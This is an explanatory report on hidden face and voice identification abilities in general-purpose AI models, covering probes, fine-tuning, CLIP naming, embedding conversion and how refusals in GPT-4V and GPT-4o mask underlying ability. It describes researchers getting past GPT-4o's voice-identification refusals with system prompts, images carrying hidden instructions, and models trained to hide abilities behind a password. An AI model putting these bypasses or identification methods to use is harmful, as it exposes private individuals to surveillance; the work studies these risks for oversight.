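# Hidden identification abilities in general-purpose AI models, and how developers can measure, restrict and monitor their reuse

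## How a model trained for one purpose gains abilities for another

General-purpose AI models are neural networks that developers train on very large collections of text, images or sound and then release for many uses, such as describing pictures or transcribing speech. This training also leaves them with *latent capabilities*, which are abilities that a model has, or can acquire with little extra work, although nobody trained it for them. These abilities may not show in ordinary use. Some affect privacy, because a model that can describe the world in detail can often tell one face, voice, writing style or street from another. *Repurposing* means using a released model outside its *intended purpose*, the use for which its developer built and described it.

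### Backbone, head and embedding

An image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds of object has two main parts. The *backbone* holds most of the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights) and turns a photograph into features, roughly measurements of shape, texture and arrangement. The *head*, often a single layer, turns those features into an answer such as "teapot". The list of numbers that passes from the backbone to the head is the photograph's *embedding*, and similar photographs have similar embeddings. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for recognising copied vision models, describes how easily someone can turn a classifier into an object detector by keeping the backbone, attaching a new head and training the result lightly.

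The new head can also name people. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five image networks already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled object photographs. They froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer to name 1,000 people. On photographs outside the training set, the networks gave the right name 34% of the time on average, and the best of them 45%, where random guessing would score 0.1%. The team's claim that these networks had never seen a human face relies on ImageNet's blurring of faces. Their second set of networks is better controlled, because they trained it themselves on a smaller object collection after eight assistants had checked the images and removed the people. Those networks still averaged 20%.

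Without learning anything about these 1,000 people, the backbone already placed different photographs of the same person close enough together for a single new layer to tell the people apart. Some of that closeness may come from hair, clothing or background. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), which compared general and purpose-built networks on faces, found that the general ones rely on the context around the face.

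### The overlearning study

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) introduced the term *overlearning* for cases where a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside that objective. Their models were small even for the time. The face models had three convolutional layers (layers of small filters that slide across the picture) and worked on images of 50 by 50 pixels.

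The researchers tested an attacker who can see a model's embedding of an input but not the input itself. The attacker collects other inputs with known attributes, runs them through the model, trains a small network to predict the attribute from the embedding, and applies that network to the target embedding. The table compares the attack's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer.

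| Data | Model's own task | Attribute read from the embedding | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Mortality index above zero | Age band | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Which of 500 people | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Scenes | Indoor or outdoor | Scene type | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
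| Yelp reviews | Review score | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Photo albums | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 88.0% | 68.5% |

In the FaceScrub row, most of the 33.7% must come from something in the features other than gender, because knowing someone's gender roughly halves the number of candidates and would raise the accuracy of a guess only from 1.4% to perhaps 3%. However, the gender classifier had trained on photographs of the same 500 people, so the result doesn't show that it could tell strangers apart. Song and Shmatikov ran a harder test for race. They trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race, and the embeddings still revealed the race of new faces about 61 to 62% of the time, almost exactly as before.

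To repurpose a model, the researchers kept its convolutional layers, added new layers on top and fine-tuned the whole model on a new dataset between 2% and 10% the size of the original. They compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Starting from the gender classifier raised accuracy at identifying faces by 7 to 15 percentage points, and starting from the age classifier raised accuracy at identifying who wrote tweets by 7 to 13 points. The paper states that repurposed models always did better, but on the medical records they did slightly worse at three of the five dataset sizes. It also reports only differences in accuracy, so readers can't tell how accurate the finished face identifier was.

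Song and Shmatikov then tried to remove the sensitive attribute during training ("censoring") and concluded that censoring can't suppress it, but their results are more mixed. On FaceScrub, training the model against a simulated attacker reduced naming accuracy only from 33.7% to 30.2%, and a technique for undoing the censoring then raised it to about 40%. A second method, which penalises the amount of information the embedding carries, cut naming accuracy to 10.6% while lowering gender accuracy by about one point, and undoing the censoring raised naming accuracy only to 16.4%. On the photo albums, however, the same method reduced accuracy on the model's main task from 77% to 30%. Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier ones available to anyone who has the whole model, and censoring the earliest layers at full strength lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by up to 45 points.

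Much larger models show the same effect. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) examined embeddings from five brain-scan models that were not trained to recognise sex. A simple classifier, tested on patients absent from its training data, predicted sex from these embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the model and dataset, where chance is 50%. The models that revealed sex most accurately were not consistently the ones that made it easiest to link two scans of the same patient, so fixing one leak may not fix the other.

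### From a prompt to full fine-tuning

The easiest way to unlock an ability is to ask for it in a *prompt*, perhaps with a few worked examples. A failed prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-NEXT 7B, a vision-language model, to pick a dog's breed from a list, and it got 31.0% right. A simple classifier using features from inside the same model got 90.4%. The classifier was trained on labelled photographs, which the prompt didn't include, but the gap still means that the visual part of the model had captured the breed and the written answer failed to use it. A version with a much larger language part got 49.4% right in its written answers.

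The next source of new abilities is *tools around the model*. Without changing the model's weights, someone can connect it to a web search, a program that crops and enlarges images, or a database of named photographs, and let it work through several steps.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a single layer, trained on a frozen model's features to test what information they hold. The attack on embeddings above is effectively a probe. Probes can overstate or understate what the features hold. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn the task by itself, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed also training the same probe on random labels. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the random one. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in training data, notes that a negative result is weak evidence. It shows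 only that a simple probe could not read the property at that point in the network.

*Fine-tuning* goes further and changes what the model computes. The cheap form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Training alters only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ and $A$ are each eight numbers across on their narrow side, together they hold about 65,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it needed up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning for the language model GPT-3, and a third of the memory. In the experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized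 datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store.

*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight. It usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model does, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so many people who could afford the cheaper methods can't afford it.

*Elicitation* is the effort to find a model's best performance, and methods that take more effort tend to get better results. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw the abilities out without it. According to their published summary, fine-tuning worked best, and prompting with a few examples worked moderately well.

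### Present, quickly learned or added

Success by any of these routes does not show where the ability came from. It may have been *present* already, as when a better prompt alone produces the right name. It may be *quickly learned* because the model's existing features happen to suit the task. Or an *added component* may supply it, as when a chatbot names a stranger after calling a face search engine, which shows only that the chatbot can use the search engine.

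Zhao and colleagues' work with faces is an example of quick learning. No object classifier contains the names of those 1,000 people, so the new layer had to learn them from labelled photographs, but the backbone could already separate the faces. Song and Shmatikov use a baseline model trained from scratch on the same small dataset, which isolates the backbone's contribution better than Zhao and colleagues' comparison with chance. The obvious check for an added component is to remove it, or to keep it and swap in a weaker model.

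Telling the first two apart is harder, since a model may fail identically before training in both cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much information the training had to put in:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits the partly trained model needs to encode the $i$-th correct answer before training on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the average number the finished model needs for a fresh example. Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-or-no questions, which takes 1 bit per answer, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the drop comes after two examples, the sum is about 2 bits, which suggests the model already had the ability and training only activated it. If the bits per answer fall steadily over 1,000 examples, the sum is about 450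 bits, and the model probably learned something new.

Measured this way, abilities already present in a model can take very little training to unlock. *Bits That Count*, which applied the measure to language models, found many cases where a single training example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between an untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* used tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, so how far such figures apply to faces or voices is a guess. For anyone worried about misuse, whether an ability was already present or quickly learned may matter less than how much training it takes to obtain, since an afternoon of fine-tuning is within reach of many people.

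### Measuring identification

*Verification* means determining whether two samples, such as two photographs, come from the same person (a one-to-one comparison). *Identification* means determining which person a sample comes from, usually by comparing it with a gallery of named samples (a one-to-many comparison). Good results on verification are surprisingly weak evidence of how well a model will do on identification.

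A verification system gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold. The *true match rate* is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent, and lower is better. Face recognition studies often report the true match rate at a fixed false match rate. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* reports that, at a false match rate of 0.01%, purpose-built face networks accepted over 98% of same-person pairs on one benchmark, while the best general model accepted 50.2%.

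The useful measures for identification are *precision*, the share of the system's answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of all targets that it names correctly. If a system tries to identify 100 anonymous people, names 40 and gets 30 right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%.

Suppose a matcher accepts 99% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Someone uses it to compare a photograph with a gallery of a million people that includes the person shown. The matcher will very probably flag that person, but it will also flag about 100 strangers, because it makes nearly a million comparisons with strangers, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false match. Recall is 99% and precision about 1%. Returning only the highest score helps when the right person is in the gallery, but when they are absent it puts a stranger's name at the top. Even at a false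 match rate of one in a million, a search of this gallery for an absent person would return at least one false name about 63% of the time, if errors are independent. With a gallery of 200 employees, the original matcher would flag a stranger about once in fifty searches. The reliability of a search therefore depends as much on the size of the gallery, and on anything the searcher knows that can shrink it, as on the matcher.

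### What the developer can see and change

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can inspect requests and answers, add filters, replace the model and close accounts. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, note that this arrangement keeps the weights from spreading and lets the provider cut off abusers. Hosting also requires monitoring and considerable resources, and it protects less once an equally capable model is free to download, since malicious users can use that one instead. Users can prompt a hosted model and build tools around it. They can train a probe only if the provider returns embeddings, and they can't access the weights.

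With a *hosted fine-tuning service*, customers upload examples and the provider does the training. LoRA suits this well because one server can hold many customers' small added matrices alongside a single unchanged set of weights. The provider can examine both the training data and later requests, and it can refuse a dataset or delete the result. It may still find it hard to tell what the model is for, since a file of voice recordings labelled 1 to 500 could serve a product that transcribes meetings or one that tracks callers.

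An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can then repurpose the model by any route, and the developer sees none of this unless they report it. Henderson and colleagues point out that users can delete a safety filter from open software in a few lines and fine-tune away a model's trained tendency to avoid harmful answers. A licence can forbid a use, but someone has to discover the breach and be able to act on it. Restricted release can also fail, as when Meta's Llama weights leaked in 2023. The developer's remaining technical protection is whatever it built into the weights beforehand, such as task blocking, which aims to increase the resources needed to later train the model for a chosen harmful task.

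## Face identification in image models

Developers train a dedicated face recogniser only on photographs of faces, labelled by person, so that its embeddings separate one person from another. General image models get no such training, but users can still identify people with them in two ways. They can *match* a photograph against a collection of labelled faces, which works for anyone in the collection. Some models can also *name* the person directly because their training data paired photographs with text. Naming needs no collection of labelled faces, but it works only for people who appeared often enough in the training data.

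### How captions teach names

OpenAI introduced CLIP, the best-known model linking images with text, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images and their captions. Each training step takes a batch of these pairs and adjusts both networks so that every image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. Nobody labels any faces, but if many photographs of an actor are captioned with the actor's name, the face may be the main thing those photographs have in common, so training strengthens the features that respond to that face and ties them to the name.

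To name someone in a photograph, a user writes one caption per candidate, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and picks the closest:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the photograph, $g(t_k)$ is the embedding of the caption with the $k$-th name, and the cosine measures their similarity, equalling 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The user can add a candidate just by typing another name.

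OpenAI's researchers tested whether CLIP could name the people in about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, without any extra training. The largest version of CLIP picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, 43.3% from a list of 1,000 and 42.2% from a list of 2,000. Random guessing would be right 1%, 0.1% and 0.05% of the time. Doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 names lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, perhaps because most of the errors at 1,000 names already involved people whose names CLIP had never properly linked to their faces.

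The researchers concluded that CLIP could not compete with commercial systems such as Google's Celebrity Recognition. They also thought it had little appeal for ordinary surveillance, because large face datasets and better specialised models already existed. On surveillance camera images, CLIP did about as well as chance at spotting small details, such as a person standing in a corner. They were concerned about niche uses that had no tailored model, because CLIP needs no training data for a new task and so lowers the skill required. They also predicted that models would need fewer and fewer photographs to link a face to a name.

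Later work supports the explanation from captions. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of face photographs from the web, with the number of photographs of each person as a rough measure of how often that person appears online. CLIP correctly named 16.0% of the photographs of people who appear only once in the set, and 87.1% of those of people who appear more than fifty times. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) uses the same link to infer that a person was probably in CLIP's training data if CLIP reliably picks the right name for their photographs.

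In another test by Rubab and colleagues, a small version of CLIP named celebrities from a list of 500 with 88.7% accuracy, about twice the largest version's accuracy with 1,000 names in 2021. They averaged four phrasings of each caption and corrected for a constant offset between image and text embeddings. The two tests also used different celebrities and photographs, so it's unclear how much these techniques contributed, but CLIP can probably do better than the 2021 figures.

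### Matching faces with frozen features

Matching doesn't depend on names, so it can also work for private individuals. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* tested CLIP's frozen image embeddings on the LFW benchmark at a false match rate of 0.01%. With tightly cropped faces, CLIP accepted 63% of same-person pairs, while AdaFace, a dedicated face recogniser, accepted 99%. With the full picture, including hair, shoulders and background, CLIP's rate rose to 71%, and that of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, rose from 65% to 82%. AdaFace, which was trained on tight crops, fell to 77%. The extra context should help the general models less when the two photographs were taken years apart. On IJB-S, a harder benchmark, at the same false match rate, CLIP accepted 30% of same-person pairs and AdaFace accepted 93%.

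General features may still contain information that the dedicated networks miss. The same study averaged AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP2, another image-text model, which raised the true match rate on one benchmark from 72.6% to 83.3% at a false match rate of one in a million. But ArcFace, another dedicated network, scored 81.3% by itself under the same conditions and gained only about one point from BLIP2. Most of AdaFace's improvement therefore seems to make up for its weakness at that threshold.

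Image models can learn to match faces without captions. DINOv2 trains on images alone. One copy of the network sees a heavily altered picture and learns to produce the same features that a second copy produces from a fuller view. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025) summarises earlier findings that DINOv2 and CLIP, without further training, both identify faces well above chance but less accurately than dedicated networks, especially in difficult photographs. In the paper's own tests, DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person for 85.4% of pairs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset, compared with 96.9% for CLIP and 50% for guessing. Names in the captions used to train CLIP may explain part of the difference between the two models.

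### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning CLIP with its own training method can make it much better at recognising faces. One team fine-tuned a small version on two public face datasets, using captions of the form "A photograph of user #X" with a different number for each person. On photographs of 530 celebrities, its accuracy at identifying the right person rose from 83% to over 95%. MagFace, a dedicated face recogniser, reached 96.6%.

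Metz and colleagues fine-tuned general models on faces, whole bodies and ordinary objects at the same time. The table compares their results with those of human viewers and of PetalFace, a dedicated face recogniser. The first two columns give verification accuracy. CP-LFW is a version of LFW in which the pose changes between photographs. TinyFace tests identification on very small, blurred faces, and its column gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first.

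| Model | LFW | CP-LFW | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 96.9% | 79.3% | 38.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 99.1% | 84.8% | 68.3% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 85.4% | 62.7% | 48.4% |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| PetalFace | 99.6% | 93.2% | 75.7% |
| Human viewers | 98.3–99.2% | 81.2% | not given |

The fine-tuned CLIP is nearly as accurate as the specialist model on LFW, which is now an easy test, but it still makes more than twice as many errors as the specialist on CP-LFW. Its large improvement on TinyFace is partly due to the fine-tuning data, which included TinyFace images.

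The fine-tuned CLIP also got slightly better at recognising objects, so a model adapted to identify people can still work as an ordinary image model. In EVA-02, a third general model given this training, faces could be told apart with almost no loss using only about 100 directions in the embedding space, which were calculated from objects alone. Deleting the face features from such a model would probably damage its object recognition too.

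It is unclear how much a general model helps someone who could train a face recogniser anyway. *FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2024) found that fine-tuned general models often beat networks trained from scratch when face data was scarce. With large face datasets, the two performed about equally, though fine-tuning needed less computing. The advantage with scarce data may matter little, because large face datasets are not hard to obtain, according to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). Synthetic data may lower the barrier further. The face recognition developer InsightFace describes a competition in which entrants adapted CLIP using synthetic faces, improved it substantially and in several cases beat the baseline.

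AdaFace and ArcFace are free to download and match faces better than CLIP does, so restricting general models would do little to stop people who only want to match faces. General models are more useful to a searcher who has no labelled photographs or wants to search in plain language.

### Asking a language model to compare faces

Multimodal language models join an image backbone to a language model, so a user can show one two photographs and ask whether they show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models on this task, using six standard test sets. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, against 97.3% for a dedicated recogniser. It scored 93.3% on LFW, fairly close to the recogniser's 99.8%, but on pairs taken about thirty years apart it scored 66.0% against 98.3%. Larger models did not reliably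 do better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3% and the 7-billion version 76.6%.

About a third of the models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored almost exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by answering "yes" to everything. Yet *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* used embeddings from the visual part of LLaVA-1.5-7B to compare tightly cropped LFW faces, and correctly matched 63% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. The model's written answers did not use the identity information in its visual features, as with the dog breeds that LLaVA-NEXT failed to name.

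Accuracy also varied by ethnic group. On Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a benchmark with four groups of equal size, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found much wider gaps for the best general model than for the dedicated one:

| RFW group | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| African | 60.4% | 98.3% |
| Asian | 65.6% | 97.7% |
| Caucasian | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| Indian | 68.4% | 98.2% |

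In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked models to score the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. On RFW, all eight models with usable scores had their highest equal error rate for the African group. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, was fine-tuned for face analysis and had an equal error rate of 35.3% for the African group and 21.2% for the Asian group. Using a single threshold for everyone widened the gaps between groups. The published differences and ratios imply that, at the threshold where FaceLLM-8B's overall false match and false non-match rates were equal, its false match rate was about 13% in one group and 60% in another.

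The pattern partly reversed on a second benchmark, IJB-C, where the Caucasian group had the highest error rate for five of the eight models. I would put more weight on RFW, which has 6,000 pairs per group. The IJB-C sample had only about 670 comparisons within the African group, so a gap of one percentage point there is about seven comparisons. Gaps between men and women on IJB-C were mostly smaller than those between ethnic groups. A small gap can also be misleading, because a model that does no better than chance has a similarly high error rate for every group.

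Asking a model about one pair at a time is also slow. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days per model on a high-end processor to make 10,000 comparisons for the IJB-C test. Each comparison was between sets of pictures, often with many pictures per person. Searching a gallery of a million people this way would be impractical, whereas software can compare stored embeddings very quickly.

These benchmarks covered small open models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not send the test photographs to commercial models because of the photographs' licences. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. There is some evidence on commercial models from 2025. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of photographs from LFW, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. When the prompt mentioned AdaFace's score and verdict and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o was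 right on 116 pairs. When the prompt only asked whether the two people were the same, it was right on all 200. Some of AdaFace's errors came from faulty cropping that had selected the wrong face, which a general model can easily notice.

The study then chose 4,000 harder pairs from IJB-S, half of them same-person pairs with low AdaFace scores and half different-person pairs with high ones. GPT-4o got 74.5% right, with the 221 pairs it declined to score counted as errors, and xAI's Grok-4 got 58.6%. AdaFace got 42.0%, but the selection guaranteed that it would do badly. On a broader sample that included 20,000 random different-person pairs, adding GPT-4o's or Grok-4's score to AdaFace's did not improve the results.

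Multimodal models are also weak at recognising faces in images from unusual cameras. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested them on matching ordinary photographs to infrared and thermal images, and a recogniser adapted for those cameras beat every multimodal model tested.

### Names from stored face embeddings

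A company that runs a face recogniser usually stores embeddings, and an embedding from a dedicated network contains no name. Rubab and colleagues showed that CLIP can sometimes supply one. They passed the same photographs through a face recogniser and through CLIP, which gave them pairs of embeddings $a_i$ and $c_i$, and then found the matrix $W$ that best converts one kind into the other:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \left\| (a_i - \mu_a)W - (c_i - \mu_c) \right\|^2$$

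Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average embeddings in each set. Fitting $W$ takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and changes neither model. Converted embeddings can then be used directly in CLIP's name test.

The researchers fitted the matrix on 3,500 photographs of 350 celebrities and tested it on 150 others. With a list of 500 names and converted embeddings from the best face recogniser, the right name came first 63.0% of the time and in the top ten 92.0% of the time. A random matrix scored 0.1%. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network, and embeddings from an older type, including the standard ArcFace, reached only about 17%.

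The matrix adds no information about any individual. The identity comes from the face recogniser and the name from CLIP, so the method fails for people CLIP cannot name. It also performs much worse when the right name may be missing from the list. In one test, half the people were missing from the list, and the threshold accepted 1% of their photographs. The best converted embeddings correctly named 25.9% of the photographs of people on the list, compared with 55.5% for CLIP's own embeddings.

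Converted embeddings can also reveal traits of people who aren't famous. Searching them with phrases such as "an old person" worked almost as well as searching CLIP's own embeddings. An image generator could turn them into portraits that usually kept the person's sex, approximate age and hairstyle, though a face recogniser would not have matched the portraits to the real person. Someone who stole a database of embeddings could therefore learn something about the private individuals in it. To fit the matrix, the thief would need paired embeddings from the recogniser that produced the database, which are easy to get if that recogniser is open and harder if it is proprietary.

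### Refusal and ability in GPT-4V

The best-documented attempt to restrict face identification in a hosted model is OpenAI's work on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how OpenAI tested the model on identifying people. For public figures, it used two sets of celebrity photographs (one of them CelebA) and a set of pictures of members of the US Congress. For private and semi-private individuals, it used photographs of employees. OpenAI found that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of such requests and "steer its accuracy rate to 0%".

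Those figures describe how the model responds when asked to identify someone. The card's accuracy tests offered five options, so guessing every time would score about 20%. A score of 0% means that the model is not answering, or at least not giving its best guess. It does not show whether the model's internal features can tell one person from another. OpenAI did not publish, alongside these figures, the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, which is needed to judge the hidden ability. GPT-4V trained on a large collection of text and images from the internet, and CLIP could already name many of the people in CelebA two years earlier, so it would be surprising if GPT-4V could not do the same.

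The distinction matters because refusals can fail while the ability remains. The card describes users who hide instructions inside an image to get past a model's safeguards. A model that refuses to name people may also still compare faces. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave a verdict on 3,779 of the 4,000 IJB-S pairs in 2025. A user with labelled photographs of 200 colleagues could ask such a model to compare a stranger's picture with each of them, without ever requesting a name. This may be an acceptable risk for a hosted model, since the provider can watch for such patterns and free software compares faces better.

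Refusal also has a downside, which blind users felt most clearly. From March 2023 OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with impaired vision, on an assistant that describes photographs from a user's phone. The pilot grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000 by September, when they requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, whether in the room, in social media posts or in pictures of themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror, so withholding it puts blind users at a disadvantage.

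OpenAI weighed the benefit to blind users against privacy, the laws on analysing faces and the risk of biased results. The person in a photograph has usually not agreed to be identified, and a feature that names people for blind users would also name them for a stalker. Testers also complained that the assistant made basic mistakes with great confidence, and a blind user may have no easy way to check a wrong name. OpenAI compromised by letting the assistant describe faces without naming anyone. It said it hoped to eventually find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

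The comparison with sighted people supports a narrower feature than open-ended naming. Sighted people recognise their friends, relatives and colleagues, and some celebrities, but can't name strangers on the street. An assistant that recognised only people who had agreed to be in a user's personal list would offer much the same ability, and a short list would keep false matches rare. The provider or the phone would have to store face embeddings, which brings back the risk of theft and raises legal questions about face databases.

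## Voice identification in speech models

A recording of speech contains both the words and the speaker's voice. A language model's ability to identify the speaker depends first on how much of that information it receives.

### What reaches the language model

In early voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribed the user's words and passed only the text to the rest of the system. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives Siri, Alexa and the first voice mode of ChatGPT as examples. If a user says "turn off the kitchen lights", the language model in such a system receives only those five words, without the speaker's pitch, accent or timbre (the quality that makes two voices at the same pitch sound different). The text can still reveal who is speaking, for instance if they give their name.

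Newer *end-to-end* models process speech without first transcribing it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes their three parts: an encoder that turns sound into embeddings, a projector that converts the embeddings into a form the language model accepts, and the language model itself. This design keeps intonation, laughter and overlapping speakers, which makes for better conversation, but it also keeps the sound of the speaker's voice.

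Many of these models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Although it was trained to transcribe speech, probes show that it retains much of the information about a speaker's voice. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), a probe on the third layer of a six-layer Whisper encoder identified the right speaker for 97.5% of Mandarin recordings, and a probe on the final layer did so for 92.0%. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) identified speakers' accents with 97.0% accuracy from the large Whisper encoder, which the audio model Qwen2-Audio also uses.

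Comparing Whisper's features directly, without training a probe, seems to work far less well. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) scored pairs of recordings by how close together eleven speech models placed them, then compared the scores with listeners' judgments of whether both voices belonged to one person. The correlation was 0.23 for a small version of Whisper and between 0.60 and 0.66 for the six networks trained to recognise speakers. These figures measure agreement with listeners rather than accuracy, and most of the pairs included a synthetic voice. Whisper's features contain information about the voice, but other things probably have more influence on which recordings it places close together.

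### OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in audio directly. In rare cases during testing, it replied in an imitation of the user's voice, so the network evidently retained enough information about the voice to reproduce it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists speaker identification as a privacy and surveillance risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify anyone by voice, but let it use words that explicitly identify the speaker. It also wanted the model to keep attributing famous quotations. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to identify a celebrity who says a random sentence.

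An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Compliance with requests the model should have answered rose from 70% to 83%, so the released version still failed on about one in six of them. Like OpenAI's figures for GPT-4V and faces, these measure the model's behavior rather than its underlying ability to identify people.

A later benchmark shows how refusals can hide an ability. In *SEA-SpeechBench*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models whether two clips came from the same speaker. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 14.5 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, 58.0. But GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Its accuracy on those questions may overstate its ability, since it could have answered only the easiest pairs, such as a man and a woman.

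He and colleagues got past the refusals with their own system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a hosted model. They started with 150 clips of each of 12 public figures, taken from YouTube videos that came out after GPT-4o's training data ended. They then removed every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone. For each remaining clip, they tried five system prompts and took the most common answer.

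GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the time, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it correctly named Donald Trump in 100% of clips, Kamala Harris in 72.1% and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, in 70.1%. Its accuracy was lowest for the poet Ocean Vuong, at 11.5%, and averaged about 51% across the 12 people.

This is good evidence that the refusals were hiding a real ability, though its size is uncertain. All 12 people have many recordings online, so the results are weak evidence about private individuals. Each figure is also a form of recall, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would answer "Donald Trump" when someone else was speaking. A model that overused his name would score well on his clips. Removing clips whose transcripts revealed the speaker helps, but the words in the remaining clips could still narrow down who was speaking. A model that had never learned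 Sanderson's voice might still name him after hearing a youngish American man talk about geometry.

### Comparing two voices without extra training

Speaker verification needs no names, so it avoids the problem of fame. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. They prompted the models to describe each voice, then decide whether the speakers were the same and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives equal error rates, for which guessing scores 50%. It includes ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network built for recognising speakers. In the harder test, both speakers in each pair are the same gender.

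| Model | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.9% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o's error rate rises steeply when the speakers in every pair are the same sex, while ECAPA-TDNN's barely changes. GPT-4o seems to rely largely on coarse traits, which it recognises well. When it mentioned the speaker's sex or accent in the same answers, it was right 97% of the time about sex and 83% of the time about accent. This makes it somewhat more likely that coarse traits and hints in the words also contributed to the names in He and colleagues' test.

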